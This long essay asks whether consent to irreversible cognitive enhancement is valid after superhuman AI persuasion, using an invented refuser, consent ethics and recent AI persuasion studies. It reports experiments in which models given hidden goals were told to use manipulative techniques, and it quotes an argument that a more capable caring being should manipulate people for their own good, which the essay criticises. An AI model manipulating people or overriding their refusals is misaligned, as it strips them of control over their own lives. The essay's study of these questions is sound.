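# Valid consent to enhancement or migration under superhuman persuasion

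## The problem: consent from someone who cannot resist the argument

Consent permits others to do what would otherwise wrong the person who gives it, as when a patient agrees to surgery. Medicine, law and everyday morality rely heavily on consent, and they generally assume that the person who agrees could have kept refusing. Advances in AI challenge that assumption. If an AI system can talk almost anyone into almost anything, agreement that follows a conversation with it may be poor evidence of valid consent. The worry is greatest for people who have declined to have their minds or bodies enhanced, because agreeing once can end the way of life they chose.

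In an invented example, a valley community of 4,000 people declines cognitive enhancement, and one of its members, Mara, has refused it for ten years. A neighbouring community of enhanced people runs an AI that will talk with anyone who wants to, and Mara talks with it for three weeks. The AI makes no threats and, as far as anyone can tell, tells her no lies. She then agrees to an irreversible enhancement. The valley has no place for enhanced residents, so she is also agreeing to leave. May anyone act on her agreement?

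Mara is a refuser, a person who has declined enhancement or has chosen to live in a community that declines it. Enhancement here means a lasting change that raises a person's mental or physical capacities well beyond the human range. It includes uploading (transferring a mind to a computer) but not glasses or coffee. Migration means moving to a community with different rules, here usually from an unenhanced community to an enhanced one. Mara's yes covers both, although she might well want only one.

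### What a yes changes, and what a no keeps in place

Consent changes other people's duties. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, gives the example of a traveller, late for a flight, who asks to borrow a car. The traveller has a duty not to take the car until the owner agrees, after which taking it no longer wrongs the owner in the way it would have. Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, called such powers remarkably magical, because a person can change the rights and obligations of others with just a nod.

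Valid consent does not always make an act right. Renzo notes that borrowing the car with the owner's consent may still be wrong, all things considered, if the trip hardly matters and the owner's family badly needs the car. Similarly, Mara's valid consent means that the surgeon does not commit the wrong of altering her brain without permission, but the operation may still be a bad idea, and it may breach a duty that the surgeon owes to somebody else.

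On Renzo's account, the power of consent serves both sides. The person who consents controls whether others wrong her, and the person who receives consent gets a fair chance to avoid wronging her. That chance depends on the consent being valid, meaning that it gives permission because it meets conditions such as competence, understanding and voluntariness. Philosophers disagree about what each condition requires. But if Mara's consent doesn't meet them, the surgeon who relies on it does her a very serious wrong, even if she agrees happily.

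When a person refuses an intervention, others still have a duty not to impose it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the consent requirement in medicine lets one non-expert veto some interventions that many expert physicians favour, even if she agreed repeatedly before changing her mind. Current practice also forbids doctors to force safe, urgent surgery on a competent adult who refuses it because of a simple misunderstanding, although consent based on a similar misunderstanding might not authorise the surgery. The entry raises a harder case, in which patients refuse treatments that reliable algorithms or language models predict they will be glad to have had. Mara was in much the same position during her ten years of refusal. Her enhanced neighbours may have been quite sure she would thank them afterwards, but their confidence did not give them permission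 to go ahead.

An adult's yes and no have equal force. Manson, in *When is a choice not a choice?*, describes this as a symmetry and contrasts it with adolescents, whose refusal of life-saving treatment can be overridden by a court in some jurisdictions. The discussion centers on what Manson calls a sham offer. Someone who asks "tea or coffee?" knowing there is only tea has not offered a choice. A genuine offer to a single person requires a commitment to respond appropriately to either answer.

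An AI that asks again after every no but treats the first yes as final comes close to making a sham offer. Suppose it asks once a week for ten years, and each conversation has an independent 1% chance of ending in a yes. The chance that the person is still refusing at the end is 0.99^520, or about half of one percent, even though no single conversation needed to be especially persuasive. A refusal therefore needs the same protection as a yes, because if anyone may reopen a refusal at any time and nobody can take back a yes, refusing only delays the yes.

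### Persuasion beyond what a person can resist

Friends, preachers and salespeople have always talked people into things, and few would say that every resulting yes is void. Mara's case differs in the strength of the persuader. Superhuman persuasion is the ability to change beliefs and choices more reliably than any human persuader can; in the extreme case, which remains hypothetical, nobody can resist it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI was already more persuasive than elite debaters and professional canvassers in text conversation, though its lead over coached debaters vanished when it had to write at human speed and length.

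AI developers have tried to define when a model's persuasive ability becomes dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out four levels, starting with content about as effective as a low-quality article. At the highest level, labelled critical, a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would stop assessing its models for persuasion and manipulation risks before release. In September 2025, Google added a risk category called harmful manipulation. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) defines it as covering models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the threshold for this category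 as exploratory.

These definitions are meant for a company deciding whether a model is safe to release, and they fit Mara's case badly. OpenAI's top level concerns people who act against their own interest, and Google's category concerns misuse. But enhancement might be very good for Mara, and the community that runs the AI might wish her well. Her consent would still be in doubt if the AI could have persuaded her regardless of what she cared about.

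The problem remains even if the AI means well. Kumar (2024), in *Consent across power differentials*, asks how someone with a lot of control over another person could respect that person's wishes, and gives the example of a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel and ask for in different settings. The babysitter can cause any sign used to check that the child agrees, perhaps without meaning to. Better prediction makes this worse. If an AI can foresee how Mara will answer under each of a thousand ways of asking, then by picking one it more or less picks her answer. The same problem arises if the AI says nothing, because it can also foresee the result of its silence.

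### Why plans for many communities lean on consent

A meta-utopia is a society made of many different communities that people are free to choose and move between. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, and writers such as Scott Alexander have since developed versions of it. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, argues that it has become the nearest thing to a consensus among effective altruists, AI alignment researchers and related groups about what a good society after advanced AI would look like. It appeals partly because nobody has to settle which way of life is best. Ramsahoye suggests that freedom of movement may be the most important measure of such a society, and wants the transition to rely on voluntary cooperation. Clark, in *Import AI 427*, summarises an essay with a similar picture, in which people choose whether to merge with machines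 and leave the planet, upload themselves, or stay unaugmented on Earth.

Such plans use consent in place of the shared idea of the good life that other political systems rely on. No one may change or move people without their agreement, and this rule keeps an enhanced community from absorbing its neighbours. Anyone who can produce agreement at will removes that safeguard without breaking the rule. Ramsahoye describes one way this could happen across a population, with AI steering people's thinking and values so gradually that they experience the change as voluntary.

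Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 400 of the valley's 4,000 people would come to want enhancement if they thought it over for long enough by themselves, and that the other 3,600 would not. A human visitor who argues for enhancement gets a yes from 80 percent of the first group (320 people) and 5 percent of the second (180 people). So 64 percent of those who say yes would have wanted enhancement anyway, and a yes is decent evidence that someone belongs to the first group. An AI that gets a yes from 99 percent of both groups collects 3,960 yeses, of which 396, or 10 percent, come from the first group. That is also the first group's share of the valley's population, so Mara's yes to this AI is no evidence of which group she belongs to.

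The calculation assumes that there is a fact about what each person would want apart from the conversation, and there may not be one. Kumar allows that wishes may be too insubstantial to be what we should respect, and leans towards continuing dialogue, in which people have recourse and can change their minds. That approach is attractive for most decisions, but it helps little with an irreversible enhancement, because Mara cannot return to her old life if she regrets the operation.

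### The dilemma

The two simplest rules for cases like Mara's are to accept every yes and to reject every yes.

If every yes counts as valid consent, refusal protects no one, and the valley's way of life lasts only until somebody with a strong enough persuader takes an interest in it. There is still a fair argument for accepting every yes. Adults do change their minds after good conversations, and it is insulting to tell them that they cannot have meant it. This argument works when the persuader's success depends on the quality of the case, but it is much weaker if the AI could have convinced Mara of the opposite just as easily.

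A bolder defence does without consent in some cases. One commenter on Kumar's post argues that a far more capable being that truly cares about a person's welfare will and should sometimes manipulate her into things she would agree to if she were as capable as it is, much as a babysitter distracts a small child from danger. The commenter would usually leave the decision to her if she can understand the alternatives and wants to decide. Kumar replies that this reasoning is worryingly paternalistic. The worry applies directly to refusers, because their enhanced neighbours could claim that nobody in the valley really understands what enhancement offers. The neighbours, or their AI, would then estimate what a wiser Mara would want, and nobody would have to take any refusal in the valley at face value.

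A rule that rejects every yes from people who first refused locks them into that answer, even if they have truly changed their minds. Some will have done so because of illness or grief, others because someone honestly presented them with a good argument. Making them wait forever is a serious harm, so it is a mistake to treat this rule as the cautious default. First answers are not free of influence either. Mara formed hers among neighbours who refuse enhancement, and a rule that ignores all her later answers favours whoever influenced her first.

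A blanket rule is also somewhat demeaning. In *Sexual Agency and Sexual Wrongs*, Rees and Ichikawa accept that predatory sexual relations across large power imbalances, such as those between professors and students, are wrong, but they deny that the weaker party is always incapable of consenting. If something similar holds for persuasion, the AI may have wronged Mara by how it persuaded her, and her consent may still be valid.

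Whole communities face the same dilemma. In his part of Ramsahoye's article, Aaron Aggarwal writes that measures protecting a community from cultural takeover, such as closed borders and filters on information, also trap its members and suppress dissent. He calls this the symmetry problem, and thinks any solution depends on whether defence can be selective rather than total. A procedure for individual consent must also be selective. It has to accept a yes from a refuser who has changed her mind and reject one that a persuader manufactured, even though the two may sound identical and the persuader may understand the refuser better than anyone else does.

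Whoever designs that procedure, or has to rule on Mara's yes, faces these tasks, roughly in this order:

1. Set the conditions that a yes must meet to be valid.
2. Measure how persuasive the persuader is.
3. Bind the persuader to rules about how it may try to influence a refuser.
4. Define the boundary between the person or community and the outside, and filter what crosses it.
5. Set rules for contact and movement between communities.
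6. Run the decision in a way that is hard to manipulate.
7. Review the yes once the person has given it, and decide whether anyone may act on it.

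## What consent must satisfy to be valid

Most of the careful work on valid consent comes from medical ethics, because hospitals have to decide every day whether a patient's agreement permits an operation. *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) lists five elements that most writers accept: disclosure (telling the person what the intervention involves and what may follow), comprehension, voluntariness, competence and the consent itself. On a quick reading, Mara meets all of them except perhaps voluntariness. She is a competent adult, the AI answered her questions truthfully, she could repeat the answers, and she said yes.

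### The standard conditions

Faden and Beauchamp treat the five elements as a checklist, not a definition. A doctor who already knows all about an operation can give well-informed consent to it even if nobody discloses anything to her.

"Informed consent" can be understood in two quite different ways. One is autonomous authorisation, in which a person intentionally authorises someone to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. The other is effective consent, which is any agreement that satisfies the rules of a particular institution. For example, Carol, who is nineteen, agrees to give a kidney to her badly injured twin after detailed talks with the transplant team and her friends. She has authorised the operation about as fully as anyone can, but her consent is not effective because the legal age for consenting to surgery in her state is twenty-one.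 Conversely, a patient who signs a form without taking it in can give effective consent without autonomously authorising the treatment.

The designers of a procedure for cases like Mara's can only write rules, and following those rules produces effective consent. In *Informed Consent: II. Meaning and Elements*, Beauchamp and Faden (1995) propose autonomous authorisation as the benchmark for such rules, though they also let institutions weigh efficiency and fairness. An agreement meets this benchmark only if it is free of control by "influences that engineer the outcome". An AI that can foresee Mara's answer to every way of asking fits that description rather well.

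Authorising also takes more than giving in. Faden and Beauchamp compare a patient who merely submits to a doctor's orders to a child who submits to a principal's spanking without permitting it. A person who authorises an act takes on some responsibility for it and gives someone else the authority to carry it out, and she has to understand that she is doing both. Doctors often overlook this. In a 1982 survey of American physicians that Beauchamp and Faden cite, only 26 percent mentioned permission, consent or agreement when explaining what informed consent meant to them. After three weeks of conversation, Mara may have run out of objections without deciding to let a surgeon alter her brain.

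Competence determines whose consent others should seek. Some philosophers, including Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, think that riskier decisions demand a higher level of competence. Beauchamp and Childress, in *Respect for Autonomy*, a chapter of their textbook on biomedical ethics, reply that a risky decision need not be a difficult one. They would require stronger evidence of competence for riskier decisions but keep the required level of competence the same. Some statutes already require stronger evidence of competence for making an advance directive (instructions for care if the person later can't decide) than for revoking one, and an American bioethics commission recommended stronger evidence for joining most research than for objecting to it. A procedure for refusers could likewise examine a yes more thoroughly than a no, without implying that people who say yes are less capable.

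However, the available checks are weak. Beauchamp and Childress report that tests of decision-making capacity give variable results and that clinicians' own judgments are often unreliable. The tests also check for weakness in the patient. Mara may have none, but the other party in her case is abnormally persuasive.

The remaining condition is voluntariness. In *The concept of voluntary consent*, Nelson, Beauchamp and colleagues (2011) hold that an act is voluntary if the person does it intentionally and is substantially free from controlling influences. They reject other writers' further requirement that a choice be authentic, meaning that it fits the person's deep and enduring values. If they are right, Mara's ten years of refusal don't show that her yes was involuntary, since people sometimes act out of character voluntarily. Whether her yes was voluntary then depends on which influences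 count as controlling.

### From persuasion to coercion

Faden and Beauchamp, writing with Nancy King, place influences on a scale from rational persuasion to coercion. As Blumenthal-Barby (2012) summarises it in *Between Reason and Coercion*, rational persuasion works through reason and argument, and coercion works through threats of harm that the person cannot resist. Manipulation covers everything in between, including incentives, flattery, lies and subliminal suggestion. On this account, coercion always controls the person, rational persuasion never does, and manipulation sometimes does, depending on how hard it is for the person to resist and how much it interferes with her understanding.

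Resistibility therefore matters for threats and tricks, but not for good arguments. This exemption causes few problems with human speakers, because no human has arguments so good that every listener gives way, and someone who wants to hold out can usually find a flaw or leave. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, discusses "hypersuasion", the philosopher Luciano Floridi's word for influence that would be irresistible and cheap to use on large numbers of people. If hypersuasion consisted entirely of honest reasons, it would belong at the harmless end of the scale because of its method but at the opposite end because of its strength.

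People who refuse might change their minds, so persuasion can't be ruled out altogether. *Autonomy, Beneficence, and Persuasion*, a 1994 dissertation on difficult hospital cases, treats successful legitimate persuasion as the key to proper consent from someone who earlier withheld it. There must be some legitimate way for Mara to get from no to yes, and we need a test for whether persuasion is legitimate.

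Some critics would judge consent by the relationship between the parties, regardless of the arguments used. Bloche (1996), in *Beyond Autonomy*, describes a dispute over doctors who advised women with HIV not to have children. One New York patient, who sued under the name Doe, had an abortion in 1988. By her account, the hospital's chief of obstetrics had told her that it would be wrong not to have one and that its high-risk clinic would no longer care for her. Threatening to withdraw care is a familiar way to invalidate consent, but the critics held that even plain advice was coercive because patient and counsellor were so unequal. Genetic counsellors had avoided giving opinions on childbearing since the early 1970s, and some of them defended this on similar grounds.

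Bloche notes that standards for consent vary with the setting: many people think prisoners cannot freely consent to medical research, but that even desperately ill prisoners can consent to treatment. Inequality alone seems too broad a reason to reject consent, because it would cast doubt on consent to almost any medical advice and on any consent an unenhanced person gives to an enhanced one, even if she had wanted the thing for years before they met.

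### Hidden influence, faulty states and sheer effectiveness

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions, while that person believes she has made up her own mind. The best argument for a test based on hiddenness is that people cannot resist influence they don't notice. Blumenthal-Barby makes this point against Faden and Beauchamp, arguing that when someone conceals an option or uses subconscious cues, the worry is that the target was unaware of the influence, however weak or strong it was. Such a test is also convenient for rule-makers, who can order a persuader to disclose its methods.

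Open pressure is the obvious counterexample. A father who tells his daughter every evening that her leaving will kill him hides nothing, and she may see what he is doing and still give in. Blumenthal-Barby classes this kind of pressure as "reason-countering" and observes that people are often quite aware of it. Disclosure wouldn't help Mara much either. The AI could begin every conversation by explaining that it has a detailed model of her, that it will raise topics in the order most likely to persuade her, and that 99 in 100 people like her eventually agree, and she would understand how it works and still say yes.

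Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) offers a test that handles the father better. Noggle argues that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions. People should believe what the evidence supports, for example, and fear what is dangerous. To manipulate someone is to try to move her away from these ideals, as the manipulator sees them. If the father knows that he will survive his daughter's departure, he is manipulating her, because he is trying to make her feel guilt that the facts don't justify. A doctor who frightens a patient about a lump that really is dangerous isn't manipulating her, even if she is persuaded largely by fear.

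Judging consent this way means checking whether the influence left the person with faulty mental states. But an influence can bypass a person's reasoning and still leave those states in good order. For example, a subliminal cue might make a smoker want to quit. Her wish is sensible and her beliefs about smoking are true, but if quitting required brain surgery, a surgeon should hesitate to operate on the strength of that wish. Klenk similarly holds that well-meant influence is ethically problematic if it bypasses reasoning, however desirable the goal. He also notes that generative AI can mislead people without any identifiable human intention. Noggle's test depends on what the influencer was trying to do, and with an AI there may be no clear answer.

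The crudest test is simply how well the influence works. Most people accept a calm conversation, distrust a speech to an excited crowd, and condemn anyone who keeps a prisoner awake for weeks while repeating a slogan. Brainwashing is wrong partly because it is cruel, but if someone could get the same results in a pleasant half-hour chat, the listener would lose just as much of her say over what she believes. Chats have been safe largely because they so often failed to persuade, so their past safety would be a strange reason to approve of this method.

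Suppose a persuader can follow a set of rules for conversation and still bring any listener to any belief. Then the rules do not limit what the persuader can achieve, and the listener's final belief is no evidence of what is true. Rules that work tolerably well for human speakers, such as bans on lying and threats, would fail in this way even if the persuader obeyed them fully. Rules that avoid this failure may still be inadequate, because a persuader who can convince most people of many things may already be too strong.

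Some very effective persuasion is harmless, which is a problem for the effectiveness test. A teacher who proves that there is no largest prime number convinces nearly everyone who can follow the proof, and a neighbour who points at smoke coming under the door soon gets everyone out of the house. To distinguish these people from a brainwasher, the test would have to measure not only how often they succeed but also how often they would succeed if they were wrong.

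Suppose the teacher convinces 99 pupils in 100 of the theorem, but would convince only 3 in 100 if she argued for its opposite. A pupil is then 33 times as likely to agree with her if her claim is true as if it is false. This ratio is 1 for the AI that got 99 percent of both groups in the valley to say yes. Under the amended test, a speaker's success in persuading people invalidates their consent if the speaker would have been just as successful when wrong.

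### An argument that is true, kind and irresistible

In the hardest version of Mara's case, everything the AI told her was true and relevant to her decision. Its only aim was for her to have a good life. It explained its methods and left her with accurate beliefs, and with hopes and fears that fitted them. Yet nobody with her history and temperament could have talked with it for three weeks and still said no. The objection to her consent therefore has to rest on the AI's effectiveness, since the AI neither hid its influence nor gave her faulty beliefs or emotions.

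There is a good case that Mara's consent is valid. Several of the philosophers Blumenthal-Barby surveys connect freedom or autonomy with responding to reasons, and Mara responded to excellent ones. Someone who understands a proof cannot help believing the theorem, but she doesn't feel trapped, and being able to go on disbelieving it would do her no good. Mara's neighbours in the valley had also been persuading her for years, probably with worse arguments. If her consent fails because the AI argued too well, then valid consent requires a less capable persuader, which is an odd requirement.

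The case against starts from the fact that nobody can soundly prove both that there is a largest prime and that there isn't, whereas there are true and important things to say on both sides of a decision like Mara's. Enhancement might give her centuries of life and let her follow mathematics that now defeats her. She would also lose her place at her sister's table, and perhaps stop wanting it. In three weeks she can hear only a small part of what is true, so somebody has to choose what she hears and when. If a different selection of true statements would have led her to an equally firm no, then the AI's selection explains why she said yes. In that case the AI made the choice, even though she expressed it in her own words and accepts the reasons for it.

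A defender can reply that an unused power is harmless. A trusted family doctor could probably talk many patients out of an operation as easily as into it, yet nobody considers those patients' consent invalid. Harry Frankfurt made a related argument about moral responsibility. In his cases, someone stands ready to make a person choose a certain way but never has to step in, because the person chooses that way unaided. Many philosophers conclude that the person is fully responsible for the choice.

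But in Frankfurt's cases the bystander does nothing, and the choice would have been the same without him. Mara had refused for ten years before she spoke to the AI. The AI used its persuasive power throughout their discussion, and that power is much greater than the family doctor's.

The AI's kindness does affect what Mara's agreement shows. If the AI would have argued against an enhancement that was bad for her, her agreement is good evidence that the AI thinks this one would be good for her. But the surgeon could have learned that by asking the AI, without involving Mara. People may hand decisions over to others. Faden and Beauchamp accept that a patient can autonomously authorise a doctor to make all her treatment decisions, and Mara could have authorised the AI in the same way. But she thinks she made this decision herself, so she has not delegated it.

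Which side is right seems to depend on why nobody like Mara could have said no. If the reasons were simply that strong, they should also convince other refusers when a much less gifted speaker sets them out clearly, and the AI should fail if it tries to argue similar people into staying as they are. Mara's consent would then be about as secure as belief in a theorem. If the AI could win on either side, it controlled her decision, and her consent fails the voluntariness condition even though nobody lied to her or wished her harm.

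Researchers could in principle test for the difference by running both trials with willing volunteers who resemble Mara. Running them on Mara herself would change what they want to measure. The trial in which the AI argues the opposite case is more informative, because in the other a plain speaker may fail just by explaining a sound argument badly. Results will often fall between the extremes, and Faden and Beauchamp require only a substantial absence of control, so someone will have to decide how much reversibility is too much.

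### Consenting to what one cannot imagine

The understanding condition would be hard to meet even if nobody tried to persuade Mara of anything. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that a person must have to know what they are like, and that may also change what she cares about most. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say that they love it, but that no human can understand it beforehand. Paul argues that nobody can make such a choice rationally in the usual way, by imagining what each future would be like for her and comparing them. An enhancement that takes Mara far beyond the human range is probably about as close as real life will come to the vampire case.

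In medical ethics, Beauchamp and Faden ask that patients understand material information, meaning what a reasonable patient needs to know to decide among the alternatives. They point out that requiring complete understanding would make informed consent impossible to obtain. People agree to have a first child, or to a first major operation, with roughly that level of understanding. If consent to enhancement required knowing what the new life would be like, no refuser could ever validly give it.

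Some philosophers would require less for valid consent. Blumenthal-Barby cites James Stacey Taylor's example of the explorer Martin Frobisher, who organised voyages to collect gold and came home with fool's gold. Taylor argues that Frobisher was self-governed even though he didn't understand what he was bringing back. That seems right about Frobisher, but it doesn't help the surgeon much. Frobisher was running his own expedition, whereas the surgeon needs a patient's permission to operate, and the patient's serious ignorance can make that permission invalid.

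A more promising reply comes from work on psychedelic therapy, which raises the same problem. Villiger (2024), in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, argues that patients often know enough to consent because they know they want to escape their present condition and that the treatment is an effective way to do it. The argument would suit a refuser who is dying or in constant pain, but it suits Mara less well if she was content in the valley, because she would be giving up a life she knows and likes for one she cannot picture.

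Paul suggests that people can still choose rationally by asking whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. Mara can answer that question without imagining the result. Proper disclosure would then tell her that she cannot know in advance what enhanced life is like, and that she may stop caring about people and things she now loves. Grasping those two facts counts as understanding, and an interviewer could test for it.

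This still leaves Mara unusually dependent on the persuader, because the less she can imagine for herself, the more her understanding consists of what the AI chose to tell her. A patient considering a hip replacement can check the surgeon's description against what she knows about walking and pain. Mara has no comparable experience, and the only people with first-hand knowledge are already enhanced. They may be delighted with their lives, but the enhancement could have caused that delight.

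### Wrongs that valid consent leaves in place

Even if the AI wronged Mara, her consent may have been valid. Rees and Ichikawa argue for a similar point using the case of Taylor, a twenty-year-old student, and Gregory, a professor in his forties who notices her infatuation and cultivates it with personal messages and then innuendo. Taylor starts the affair and is happy in it. In their view, denying that she consented would be a form of "agential demotion", which means treating someone who can consent as if she could not. It would also force her to choose unfairly, later on, between recognizing that Gregory had wronged her and believing that she had been capable of deciding for herself.

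Rees and Ichikawa would also put considerable trust in the judgment of a person in Taylor's position that she consented, or that someone had mistreated her. They would trust her much less if she said that nobody had mistreated her, partly because predators often work to keep their victims from noticing. So a report from Mara that the AI treated her well would be weak evidence that it did. Her report that she consented would normally be strong evidence, since people tend to know their own attitudes better than outsiders do. But here the persuader may have shaped both her attitude and her confidence in it, so a reviewer should give even this report less weight than usual.

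The law can already prohibit conduct without denying that anyone consented. Rees and Ichikawa point out that under Canada's criminal code, an adult accused of certain sexual offences against someone under sixteen cannot use the young person's consent as a defence. The code does not state that the young person was unable to consent. A rule for refusers could work the same way. It could bar surgeons from acting on consent that an AI obtained by forbidden means, or penalise whoever ran the AI, without declaring Mara unable to make up her own mind.

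Such a rule would need its own justification. Ruth Faden, in a letter that Bloche quotes, wrote that classifying a policy as coercive or manipulative does not settle whether it is wrong. Blumenthal-Barby wants ethicists to rely less on the labels and to ask, among other things, whether the person knew how the influence worked, how she feels or would feel about it, and what she could reasonably expect from someone in that relationship to her. If the enhanced community had told Mara that its AI was there to answer questions, but the AI spent three weeks trying to recruit her, the valley would have a fair complaint against that community even if a reviewer found her consent valid and let the operation go ahead.

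## How much more persuasive than people AI systems are

The doubt about Mara's consent depends largely on how persuasive the AI that spoke to her was. If it was about as persuasive as a good salesman, the ordinary rules for salesmen might be enough. Researchers have compared current AI systems with some very good human persuaders, mostly in short typed conversations about politics, and the AI systems were more persuasive.

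### Debaters, canvassers and the public

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They preregistered all four, filing their plans before collecting any data. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. A persuader's effect is the number of points by which its listeners ended up more favourable than the control group.

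All the human persuaders except the ordinary members of the public competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 people who had competed over three weeks. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the proposals that everyone argued for. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

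| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, moved people by about 13 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. The most persuasive human, a coached debater, was still 4 points behind the AI.

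The returning debaters spent about eight hours using a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could talk to the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could easily be due to chance.

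Mara started out opposed, so the results for opponents matter most here. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either the model Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, a lead of 14.7 pence. Clark, in *Import AI 462*, gives the lead as 10.8 pence, a figure from an earlier version of the paper.

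### Where the advantage comes from

In the coaching experiment, the researchers also tested an AI with limits on its speed and message length. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI normally wrote 294 words almost instantly. The limited AI had to write messages of roughly the debaters' length and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

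Slowing the AI cut the checkable claims it made in each conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the 13 groups of persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. Listeners also thought the slowed AI's arguments were weaker and that they had learned less from it, while their sense that it understood them fell only about half as much. So the AI's lead seems to come mainly from how much it can tell people in the time available. It is less clear why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one that matters to a particular listener, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

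Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal persuasion, and listeners who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of making things up. The test in the previous section is whether a speaker would have succeeded just as well when wrong. The experiments cannot settle that directly, because the debaters had picked the sides they expected to argue best and the AI argued the same sides. But an advantage that depends on the number of claims and hardly at all on their truth would probably remain if they argued the opposite sides.

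Limiting an AI's message rate is a possible filter, but a slowed AI could still be unsafe. The slowed AI equalled champion debaters who had trained specifically to beat it, and few refusers have ever had to hold out against such people. Slowness also matters less when there is plenty of time. The slowed AI sent about 350 words in a typical conversation and the unrestricted one about 1,900, so with one conversation a day, the slow version could tell Mara as much in less than a week as the fast version could in a quarter of an hour.

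The result is also weak evidence about more capable systems. The researchers fixed how many words the AI could send, but a better persuader might choose its words better. If a system could predict which of its 37 claims would persuade a particular listener, it could send only that one, and the limit would have almost no effect. The models had instructions to persuade by providing information, which is the strategy that a word limit weakens most.

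### Policies, investments and supplements

An AI trying to get Mara's agreement could also use worse methods than presenting many facts. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine studies, covering public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. They gave the model a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to prefer the riskier of two investment funds. In one condition they told it to use manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear and guilt. In another they gave it the goal without telling it to manipulate, and told it not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model.

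The table gives the share of people who switched sides, among those who started on the opposite side from the model or the cards.

| Topic | Cards | Model with a goal only | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when it was instructed to manipulate, compared with 8.8 percent when it was given only the goal. Yet the two versions changed the minds of about the same share of people on policy and finance. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of mind, while attacks on other groups and attempts to cast doubt on people's sources were associated with more. A reviewer who finds few manipulative phrases in Mara's conversations therefore learns little about how strongly the AI influenced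 her.

The finance results come closest to showing the reversibility that would undermine her consent. The model argued for the safe fund with some people and the risky fund with others. Across both groups, it switched more than 60 percent of those who had preferred the other fund. The fund people ended up favouring depended a good deal on which one the model had to recommend. However, the researchers had invented both funds, so nobody had a long-held preference for either.

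The model did worst on health, the topic nearest to Mara's decision. Without instructions to manipulate, it switched no more people than the cards did. This result is only mildly reassuring. The health cards were unusually effective, perhaps because they looked like reviews by other users. Participants also found the model repetitive and unhelpful on health, and Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its built-in safety training made it less engaging. An enhanced community that wanted recruits would presumably use a model without that training.

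People's actions changed less than their opinions. In the finance study, the share of people who staked bonus money on their chosen strategy rose from 52 percent with the cards to 60 percent or slightly more with the model. The model had no clear effect on spending in the policy and health studies. Google DeepMind bases its tests for harmful manipulation on these experiments. The experiments included no human persuaders, so they cannot show whether the model would have done better than a person with the same hidden goal.

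### Persuasion over weeks and months

Most of the effect of a single conversation fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted 2,782 of their participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after one month.

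Some effects last longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an experiment in which talking to an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points, and the change persisted two months later. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), people became moderately more willing to admit that they might be wrong, with no detectable decline after 14 days. But in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), an AI tutor corrected false beliefs better than a textbook did, and its advantage shrank over time.

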